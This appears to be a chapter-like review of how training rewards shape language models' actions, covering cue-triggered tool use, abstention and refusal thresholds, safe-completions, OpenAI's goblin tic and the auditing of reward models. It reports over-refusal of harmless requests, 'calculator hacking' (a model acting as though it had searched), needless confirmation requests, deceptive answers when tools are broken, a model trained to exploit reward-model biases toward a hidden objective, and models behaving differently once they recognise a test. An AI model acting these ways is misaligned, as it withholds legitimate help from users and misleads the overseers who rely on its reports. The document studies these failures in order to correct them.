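Zeng and colleagues conclude that the penalty cut unnecessary calls without lowering accuracy. This is fair for GSM8K, where the 7B model made far fewer calls and scored the same, but less certain for the harder AIME competition problems. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, and the 7B model's 4.2-point drop on the 2024 set amounts to ten of 240 answers. The drop could be chance, or the penalty could have removed some useful calls.

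### Searching in response to a label

A model can also learn to call tools in response to an irrelevant feature of the prompt. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Spurious Tool Use* with 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from a Python interpreter. In each training run, they added a cue to every question of one kind. The cue was unrelated to whether any particular question needed a tool.

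Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. Three cues went with factual questions: a label that looked like a web index entry, the tag "[REFERENCE]", and an instruction to put the final answer between special markers. Three others went with mathematics problems: the header of a Python notebook cell, the first line of a Python script, and the tag "[CODE]". The researchers then tested the model on the same questions with and without the cue.

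The table shows how often the models trained with search-related cues searched the web on mathematics problems. The training problems come from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a separate, easier set.

| Cue | DeepMath, without → with cue | GSM8K, without → with cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web index label | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| "[REFERENCE]" | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |
| Answer-format instruction | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |

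The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. Before training, the model almost never searched on these problems, with or without a cue. The new habit was often hard to detect from accuracy. GSM8K accuracy was 83.0% with the web index label and 84.4% without it, so a developer watching only the score could easily have missed that the model was searching on two problems in five. The answer-format instruction lowered GSM8K accuracy much more, from 93.4% to 81.6%. This 11.8-point drop is larger than the 9.5-point rise in searches, so the searches alone cannot account for it.

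The code-related cues did not produce a comparable habit. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the model had learned each task. Over 30 training steps, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. A model that has not learned to benefit from a tool has few successful uses of it to associate with a cue.

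The meaning of the cue also mattered. When the factual questions carried code-related cues, needless searches on mathematics rose by at most 3.5 points, even though the model had learned to search. Search-related cues on the mathematics problems did not create a habit of running Python on factual questions. So the habit appeared only when the model had learned the task and the cue also suggested the tool. The role of competence is still uncertain because the experiment compared only two kinds of task, which also differed in subject and tool.

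Yang and colleagues then varied the share of examples with the answer-format instruction that were factual questions. When the share was 80% or more, the instruction raised searches on DeepMath by 12 to 22 points. At 70% or less, the increase was at most about 2 points. They describe this as a threshold, but they ran each setting only once, so its exact position is uncertain.

Their remedy is to subtract 0.5 for every call that a judge considers unnecessary. The judge, GPT-5 Nano, sees the question, the type of tool and what the model sent to it. Earlier methods, such as the one in *Acting Less is Reasoning More* by Wang and colleagues (2025), penalise excess calls to reduce costs. The necessity penalty instead targets calls triggered by a cue. It cut the search rate on the mathematics problems to 0.3% or less with every cue. With the cue present, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 82–86% without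 the penalty to about 92% with it.

### When the judge is wrong

The penalty works only as well as the judge recognises useful calls. Suppose the judge wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of useful calls. Each useful call then carries an average penalty of $0.5f$, so it is worth making only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than that. For the search tool that raises accuracy from 85% to 90%, $f$ must stay below 10%, while for a call that raises accuracy by 40 points, the limit is 80%.

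Missing needless calls matters less than flagging useful ones. Even if the judge catches only one needless call in ten, such a call still lowers the reward by 0.05 on average and brings no benefit. A smaller penalty therefore protects better against false alarms while still discouraging waste. With a penalty of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the search tool would remain worthwhile until the judge flagged half of its useful calls. However, GRPO weakens this protection because it divides by the standard deviation.

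False alarms also add up over a long task. If an agent needs five calls and the judge wrongly flags 40% of them, the expected penalty is 1, which equals the reward for a right answer. The agent then scores better by giving up on the task.

Some of the judge's mistakes are likely to be systematic. Its instructions count a call as necessary only if "a competent model" could not answer correctly without the tool. The model in training has only 7 billion parameters and may not know things that a stronger model does. When it searches for one of these things, the judge could flag the search every time, and the search would then have to raise accuracy by more than 50 points to outweigh the penalty. The instructions also treat double-checking as unnecessary, although it may catch errors.

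Yang and colleagues report the penalty's effect only on mathematics problems, where searches are hardly ever useful. A judge that flagged every search would have produced the same result there. To find out whether the model still made useful searches, a developer would also have to compare search rates and accuracy on factual questions before and after adding the penalty.

Another way to decide whether a call is necessary is to measure how often the model succeeds without it. Zeng and colleagues had models attempt each GSM8K training problem 1,024 times. They then paired responses to the same problem, one with few calls and one with many, and trained the models to prefer the one with fewer. This reduced one 32B model's calls by 83% and raised its accuracy by 3 points. For Qwen3-8B, calls fell by 23% and accuracy rose by 1 point. The measurement reflects what the model can do rather than what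 a stronger judge expects of it. But it takes many attempts, requires questions whose answers a program can check, and becomes outdated as the model improves.

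## Refusing, abstaining and answering

A language model can answer a question, say that it does not know (*abstention*), or refuse on safety grounds. Each is a type of action, like a tool call, and training can give each its own reward. The relative sizes of those rewards determine how sure the model should be before it answers.

### The answering threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses $k$ and abstaining earns $a$. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns $p - (1-p)k$ on average. It is the better choice when this exceeds $a$, which means

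$$p > \frac{a + k}{1 + k}$$

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answer when $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Under the first rule, even a wild guess is better than abstaining. In the third row, a bonus of 0.2 for abstaining makes the model decline questions that it would have got right 50% to 60% of the time. If every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally common, the bonus cuts wrong answers from 12.5% of all questions to 8%, and right answers from 37.5% to 32%. The same bonus matters less when the penalty for errors is larger. With $k$ at 3, it raises the threshold only from 0.75 to 0.80.

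The last two rows set the same threshold because multiplying the rewards in the bottom row by 4 and subtracting 3 gives the rewards in the row above. GRPO therefore treats the two rules identically, though an algorithm with a KL penalty and no division by the standard deviation would not.

GRPO in effect estimates $p$ from the group. When $k$ is 1 and $a$ is 0, abstaining gets a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. In a group with two right answers, three wrong ones and three abstentions, each abstention gets about +0.16. If a lucky guess had made one of the wrong answers right, each abstention would get about −0.16 instead, reversing the update.

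Other rewards can shift the threshold too. A length penalty can make a model overconfident, and a bonus for checking with the user can make it ask for confirmation needlessly.

### Grading that favours guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep stating falsehoods confidently because most tests use the rule in the first row of the table. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best. Developers choose data and methods that raise benchmark scores, so a benchmark's grading rule can influence training much as a reward does, even though the benchmark does not train the model directly.

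Results in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) show how much such grading can hide. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong without web access. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and gave no answer to about half the questions. Accuracy alone puts the older model ahead. If each error costs a point, the older model averages −0.51 per question and the newer one −0.04. (Both would have done better under this rule by always abstaining.)

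Kalai and colleagues propose adding to each test question a confidence target $t$ and an instruction to answer only if more than $t$ confident, because a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The preprint misprints the second penalty as 2.) They want mainstream benchmarks to adopt this rule, since a few specialised tests of hallucination cannot outweigh many tests that reward guessing.

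The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reports a test of how the grading rule affects whether a simple safeguard seems worth using. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table shows scores without and with this check.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
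|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Developers would adopt the check if they scored models with the stated penalty, but not if they ranked them by accuracy. The check also raised scores when graders applied the penalty without telling the model, so most of the change in incentive comes from the scoring. Telling the models about the penalty did help, though. Without the check, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they were still answering too often.

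### Objections to confidence targets

Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* raises a commercial objection, predicting that users would quickly abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30% of their queries. This is a guess rather than a measurement, but new benchmarks would not remove the commercial pressure it identifies. The researchers acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold in real prompts.

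Another objection is that many errors are not guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* (2026) points to TruthfulQA, a test on which models repeat common human misconceptions. A model that is 95% confident in a misconception will state it even when the confidence threshold for answering is 0.9. Penalties for errors can reduce only the errors that the model has some reason to doubt.

Models also do not always guess when they can abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o could decline multiple-choice questions and was given no confidence threshold for doing so. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. That is the right threshold for a model that gains one point for a correct answer, loses about 3.3 for a wrong one and gets nothing for abstaining. Even if accuracy-based benchmarks affected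 GPT-4o's training, they did not make it guess at every opportunity.

Stating a threshold may also fail to change behaviour as intended. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages of their training. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

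In another test, Moon told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right and asked them whether to give it. Their choices still hardly depended on the threshold, so poor estimates of their own knowledge cannot fully explain this. Larger models may do better, since the four frontier models in the SimpleQA experiment abstained more as the penalty rose. But a high abstention rate alone is weak evidence that a model is following the rule.

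A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model, by estimating the chance that each answer is right and withholding the answer if the estimate is below $t$. In Moon's tests, the share of questions answered never increased as the threshold rose, as the method guarantees. The method still needs accurate estimates. When Moon fitted the estimates on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, the method did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than adding the "I abstain" line.

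### Rewarding abstention during training

A developer can also build the threshold into the reward. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO, using rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 0.5. They compared this with a binary reward that also gave −1 for abstaining. That reward lowers the threshold to zero, so the model should always guess.

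The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model can consult retrieved documents. R-Tuning, one of the comparison methods, trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it failed in all 256 attempts.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Imitating reference answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
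| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The binary reward nearly eliminated abstention, as expected from the formula. TruthRL's accuracy was 3.7 points lower, but its error rate was half that of the binary reward. The loss of accuracy was larger on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning. Right answers fell from 26.1% with the binary reward to 15.0% with TruthRL, while wrong answers fell from 73.7% to 15.9%.

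Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, which allows a direct check of the formula:

| Reward for abstaining | Predicted threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model abstained more often as the reward for abstaining rose. Between the second and third rows, it declined another 9.7% of the questions, and its share of right answers fell by 6.1 points. This suggests it would have answered about 63% of those questions correctly, which is within the predicted range of 50% to 75%. The same calculation for the first and second rows gives only about 13%, below the predicted 25% to 50%. These comparisons are a rough check because each row is a separate training run.

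They conclude that a neutral reward for abstaining is best, but they judge this by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which also gives abstention zero. The right reward depends on how much users value an honest "I don't know". If an abstention were worth half a point to users, the model trained with +0.5 would score 51.6 and the neutral one 49.2. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off and finds that moderate rewards for abstaining can cut wrong answers substantially without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

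A model that learns to abstain can also abstain on questions it could answer. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% of problems and got 2.4% right. The TruthRL model abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training.

Rewards like TruthRL's can teach a model that is usually wrong early in training to abstain on every question, much as a step penalty can teach an agent to quit. Moon cites a 2026 study by Che and colleagues in which reinforcement learning with an option to abstain could produce this behaviour.

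OpenAI rewarded giving up only when it was clearly correct. It gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, for example because a tool was broken, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not finish. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive responses in 11% of tests with broken browsing tools, compared with 61% for the earlier o3. When a question referred to a missing image, the rates were 9% and 87%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole improvement.

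### Refusals of harmless requests

The same formula describes safety refusals if $p$ is the chance that a request is harmless. Suppose helping with a harmless request earns 1, helping with a harmful one loses 4, and refusing earns nothing. The model should then refuse when the chance of harm exceeds 20%. A bonus of 0.5 for refusing lowers that threshold to 10%, so the model should also refuse requests that are 80% to 90% likely to be harmless.

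If every prompt in safety training is harmful, the model can refuse everything without losing reward. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, write that safety training often causes *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. They add harmless prompts and a reward for helpfulness to their training to stop the model from collapsing into strict refusals.

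A mixture can still mislead the model if harmful requests are much more common in training than in use. Suppose half the training prompts are harmful, and an alarming phrase appears in 40% of the harmful prompts and 4% of the harmless ones. A training prompt with the phrase is then 91% likely to be harmful, so refusing it is the better choice. If only 1% of real requests are harmful, a request with the phrase is 9% likely to be harmful. A model that learned to refuse whenever the phrase appears would refuse 4% of harmless requests.

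Recent measurements suggest that over-refusal is now uncommon in ordinary use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates of 2.3% for Beam, 2.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 4.3% for GPT-OSS-120B on 100,000 real prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Some of these prompts may have been harmful, so the rate of mistaken refusals is probably lower. The overall rates also don't show differences between topics. Beam was less willing than other models to help with harmless requests on subjects related to safety.

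The older over-refusal tests no longer distinguish well between models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent prompts from ten public test suites to six commercial models in August 2026 and found that the classic over-refusal suites were close to saturated. Jordan counted refusals written by the model separately from requests blocked by the providers' safety classifiers. A user may see little difference between the two, but changing the reward for refusing affects only the model's own refusals.

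### Scoring what the answer contains

Rewarding refusal requires deciding which requests to refuse, and small changes in wording can change that decision. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had learned when to refuse, fully answered the prompt phrased as an engineering problem and refused the blunter one.

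Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the response instead. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is the helpfulness of the response and $s$ is its compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A refusal earns no bonus of its own.

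Suppose the reward is a response's helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. For a risky question, a detailed answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a general answer scores 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. Their rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so the general answer is best. For a harmless question, a full answer earns 1 and a bare refusal still earns 0.1. A response with a safety score of zero earns nothing, however helpful it is. If the scores were added instead, a fully helpful but dangerous answer would earn as much as a safe but useless one.

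Multiplying the scores can still reward trading some safety for detail in borderline cases. A detailed answer with a safety score of 0.7 earns 0.7, more than the general answer's 0.6. Whether this happens depends on how severely the safety model penalizes minor violations.

Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches in models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The new method improved safety on *dual-use* prompts, which could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, and left it about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than one point on a four-point scale on malicious ones. Part of the gain on malicious prompts comes from the scale, which by definition gives a hard refusal the lowest score.

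Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained one in 30%. Clearly unsafe responses fell by a third.

The remaining failures also tended to be milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 and o3 differ in more than their safety training, and OpenAI ran all of these evaluations on its own models.

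In the controlled comparison, safe-completions produced slightly more unsafe responses to malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-main, the faster GPT-5 model, did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, but significantly better on requests for illegal advice, which OpenAI attributes to safe-completions.

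### The case for rewarding refusal

A refusal is much easier to check than a safe partial answer. *RefusalBench* (2026) uses a program to search the first 600 characters of each response for strong refusal phrases on 15 requests that every model should refuse, even though it argues that refusal rates misrank models on biology research prompts. A judge has to know which details about a dangerous pathogen matter before it can decide whether a general answer leaves out enough of them, and a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

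A plain refusal also gives a persistent user less to work with. Yuan and colleagues describe attacks that start with a seemingly legitimate purpose and steer a general discussion towards specific materials and quantities. Their reward model scores one response at a time, so answers that are harmless individually could each pass even if they are harmful together. In the clearest cases, their policy still bases refusal on the request. If a user states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse even when the information itself is permitted.

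The simple phrase-matching check is reliable only for prompts already identified as harmful. Used on all prompts, it would also reward over-refusal. It also misreads less clear-cut replies. When Moon graded 240 replies to factual questions as right, wrong or abstaining, a text-matching rule agreed with carefully checked labels 83.8% of the time, compared with 97.1% for a language model.

A developer can also improve a model's refusals without changing which requests it refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does this by steering refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. A simple rule could still check whether the model refused, and a judge would need to assess only the explanation and the alternatives.

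## Finding an unnoticed action preference and removing it

A developer who rewards refusals knows that the reward exists and can monitor its effects. OpenAI did not have that knowledge when its models began to mention goblins. When a preference is unintended, developers have to notice it in the model's behaviour, trace it to its source and remove it without creating another.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

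After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. This did not look alarming at the time, but a few months later, with GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed an even bigger increase.

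The words were concentrated in one of the personalities that ChatGPT users can choose. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. But mentions had also grown from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was contributing.

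Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs that the model had produced during reinforcement learning. They checked how the reward signals scored outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" against outputs from the same task with neither word. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

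It was important to compare outputs from the same task. Requests for fantasy stories might produce both more goblins and higher scores, and a comparison across tasks would then find a link even if the reward ignored goblins. (A score difference that depends only on the prompt would not change the policy anyway.)

Even so, two outputs from the same task can differ in more than one word. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. To check whether the word itself earned extra points, a developer would have to change only that word and score both versions. The policy can learn to use the word whether or not the word itself earned points, because training reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer.

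OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the habit also appeared without them. The researchers found that mentions grew by nearly the same proportion during training in both conditions, though from a much lower starting point without the instructions.

Later training reinforced the habit. OpenAI reused some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given texts. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

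Once a habit has entered the training data, removing the reward that caused it is not enough to remove the habit. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the researchers found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them in Codex.

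### Answering old conversations with a new model

OpenAI found the goblins because people complained about them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a way to look for unwanted habits before users encounter them. They take real ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and separate language-model graders estimate how often each known kind occurs. After release, the same graders measure the real rates so developers can check their forecasts.

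Two of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked are needless actions. In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched. In *confirmation hacking*, it asks for confirmation or clarification it doesn't need instead of completing the task. The table gives cases per 100,000 replies.

| | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
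|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |

The simulation correctly predicted a large fall in confirmation hacking. It also predicted a fall in calculator hacking, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues measured both behaviours but did not trace either to a particular reward.

They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. To test this, they had GPT-5.4 reply again to conversations from its own deployment. This kept users' requests the same, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. If that environment had been a perfect copy, their largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main cause was a sampling system that differed from the real product's, and they have since fixed it.

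Tools are hard to simulate because their results depend on things outside the conversation, such as the current contents of a website or a folder. Williams and colleagues studied this problem using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A language model simulated the tools and could consult the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of online services. Another model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the rate expected from random guessing.

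Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later audited a simulated deployment of that model, they found calculator hacking as a new behaviour. They know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT over the period they studied, so this is a single, retrospective success.

A larger sample lets the audit detect rarer habits. With about 700,000 conversations, Williams and colleagues calculate that they should detect any new misbehaviour that occurs more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies. This assumes that the audit recognises anything that appears at least ten times. Calculator hacking would appear about 250 times in such a sample at its real rate, but only about 12 times at the forecast rate, which is below the threshold of 2.9 per 100,000.

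The method's forecasts are useful but uneven. In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual test sets, made up of difficult prompts that had caused misbehaviour before, predicted it in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts across all 20 categories were no better on average than assuming no change from GPT-5.2.

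Simulated conversations also look real to the model. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from ordinary evaluations. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so how often it takes an action on a benchmark may not match how often it does so in use.

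### Investigating a model with a known secret

Researchers can't easily tell how well an investigation works unless they know what there is to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) therefore built a model with a known hidden objective. They trained it on invented documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit many of these biases. The model also exploited biases that were described in the documents but left out of the later training.

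Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three of them, which had access to its weights and training data, discovered that its objective was to get high scores from reward models. Their methods included searching the data, prompting the model to behave in revealing ways and studying its internal activations. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find the objective.

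This suggests that outsiders who can only talk to a model may miss the source of a strange habit. But the experiment was easier than a real case in one respect, because the training data included documents that explicitly described the biases. OpenAI's training data mentioned goblins, but no document in it explained why mentioning them was rewarded.

Developers can also examine the reward model directly. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that starts with 50 pairs of responses and proposes explanations for why the reward model scores one response in each pair higher. To filter out explanations that merely sound plausible, the method keeps an explanation as a possible bias only if people preferred the other response and the explanation passes a counterfactual test in both directions.

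Lamparth and colleagues cite a similar audit by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, who rewrote responses to change one attribute without changing their length. They tested 17 attributes on a leading reward model. For 10 of them, the reward model gave higher scores to responses with the attribute, while a strong language model judged those responses worse. These attributes included triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues caution that a policy trained on these scores may not learn every such bias.

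### Removing a direction from a reward model

When the preference comes from a separate reward, as with the Nerdy personality, a developer can switch that reward off. A bias inside a learned reward model is harder to remove because the same network also scores quality. Fein and colleagues reduced length bias in their five reward models, then applied the same method to other biases.

A reward model turns a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers, $h$, and then usually computes the score as a weighted sum of them:

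$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

To find the part of $h$ that represents length, Fein and colleagues fed the reward model pairs of correct answers to the same questions, one concise and one padded. They averaged $h$ over the padded answers, subtracted the average over the concise ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$, called a *probe*. The correction subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along it:

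$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

With α at 1, nothing along that direction remains. Putting the new $h$ into the formula for the score gives

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$$

Here $p \cdot h$ measures how strongly the response shows the feature, and $w \cdot p$ is the score the reward model gives per unit of the feature. If these are 2 and 0.3, the response was getting 0.6 points for the feature, and the correction subtracts them. If $w \cdot p$ is negative, as it might be in a reward model that penalises padding, the correction gives points back, so it can reduce a bias in either direction.

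Replacing $w$ with $w - \alpha(w \cdot p)p$ and leaving $h$ unchanged would change the score in the same way. *BiasReducer* (2026), a later method, also edits only $w$ to correct a reward model for features such as length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It can adapt to new data without labels showing which responses people preferred.

Fein and colleagues also built a probe for expressions of doubt. They compared answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" with the same answers stated directly. Before the correction, all five reward models scored wrong answers higher when those answers sounded certain. The reward models also picked correct answers 22.6% less often, on average, when the doubtful opening was added. After the correction, each reward model favoured direct answers when it could identify the right answer and doubtful ones when it could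 not.

Removing too much can destroy useful information. In another test, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. Ideally, the "high" label scores highest only when the reward model has identified the right answer. The table shows how closely these two outcomes correlate at different strengths of correction.

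| Reward model | None | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A full correction doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for both Llama models, whose labels had been more informative to begin with. The right correction strength depends on the reward model, so a developer has to measure it for each one.

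The corrections did little harm to the reward models' general accuracy. On RewardBench 2, a broad test of whether a reward model can pick the better response, average accuracy was 70.1% before correction and between 69.3% and 70.1% after it. The statistical test ruled out a loss as large as 5 percentage points, about the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard, but a smaller loss remains possible.

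The length probe also helped when a reward model chose the best of 64 responses. On general requests, the average strength of the correlation between length and score among responses to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On school mathematics, the share of correct choices rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

This method did not fix sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured agreement in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they otherwise judged correctly. No correction reduced this without doing other damage, such as also reducing agreement with users who were right. The models seem to represent agreement and correctness along overlapping directions, so subtracting one removes part of the other.

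### When one bias replaces another

A correction can succeed on the reward model and still make the trained policy worse. Lamparth and colleagues call one form of this *reward bias substitution*, in which removing one bias from a reward pushes the policy towards another.

They demonstrated it with a length penalty. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on general requests, with Skywork-Llama-8B scoring the responses. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each score and ran each version four times. They then tested the models on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, and asked for a confidence estimate with each answer.

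| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model trained with the strongest penalty was 15 percentage points less accurate on factual questions than the model trained without one, and slightly more confident. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed these problems and considered the penalty a success. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes,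 so the penalty was responsible.

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to how reward models score expressions of doubt. Hedges make a response longer, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher anyway. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure whether confidence actually received more reward in the trained models' responses. It also accounts for the small rise in confidence more directly than for the fall in accuracy, which produced most of the increase in calibration error.

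The size of the effect is uncertain too. The 95% interval for accuracy under the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%, and the changes under the weaker penalty are hard to distinguish from chance. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

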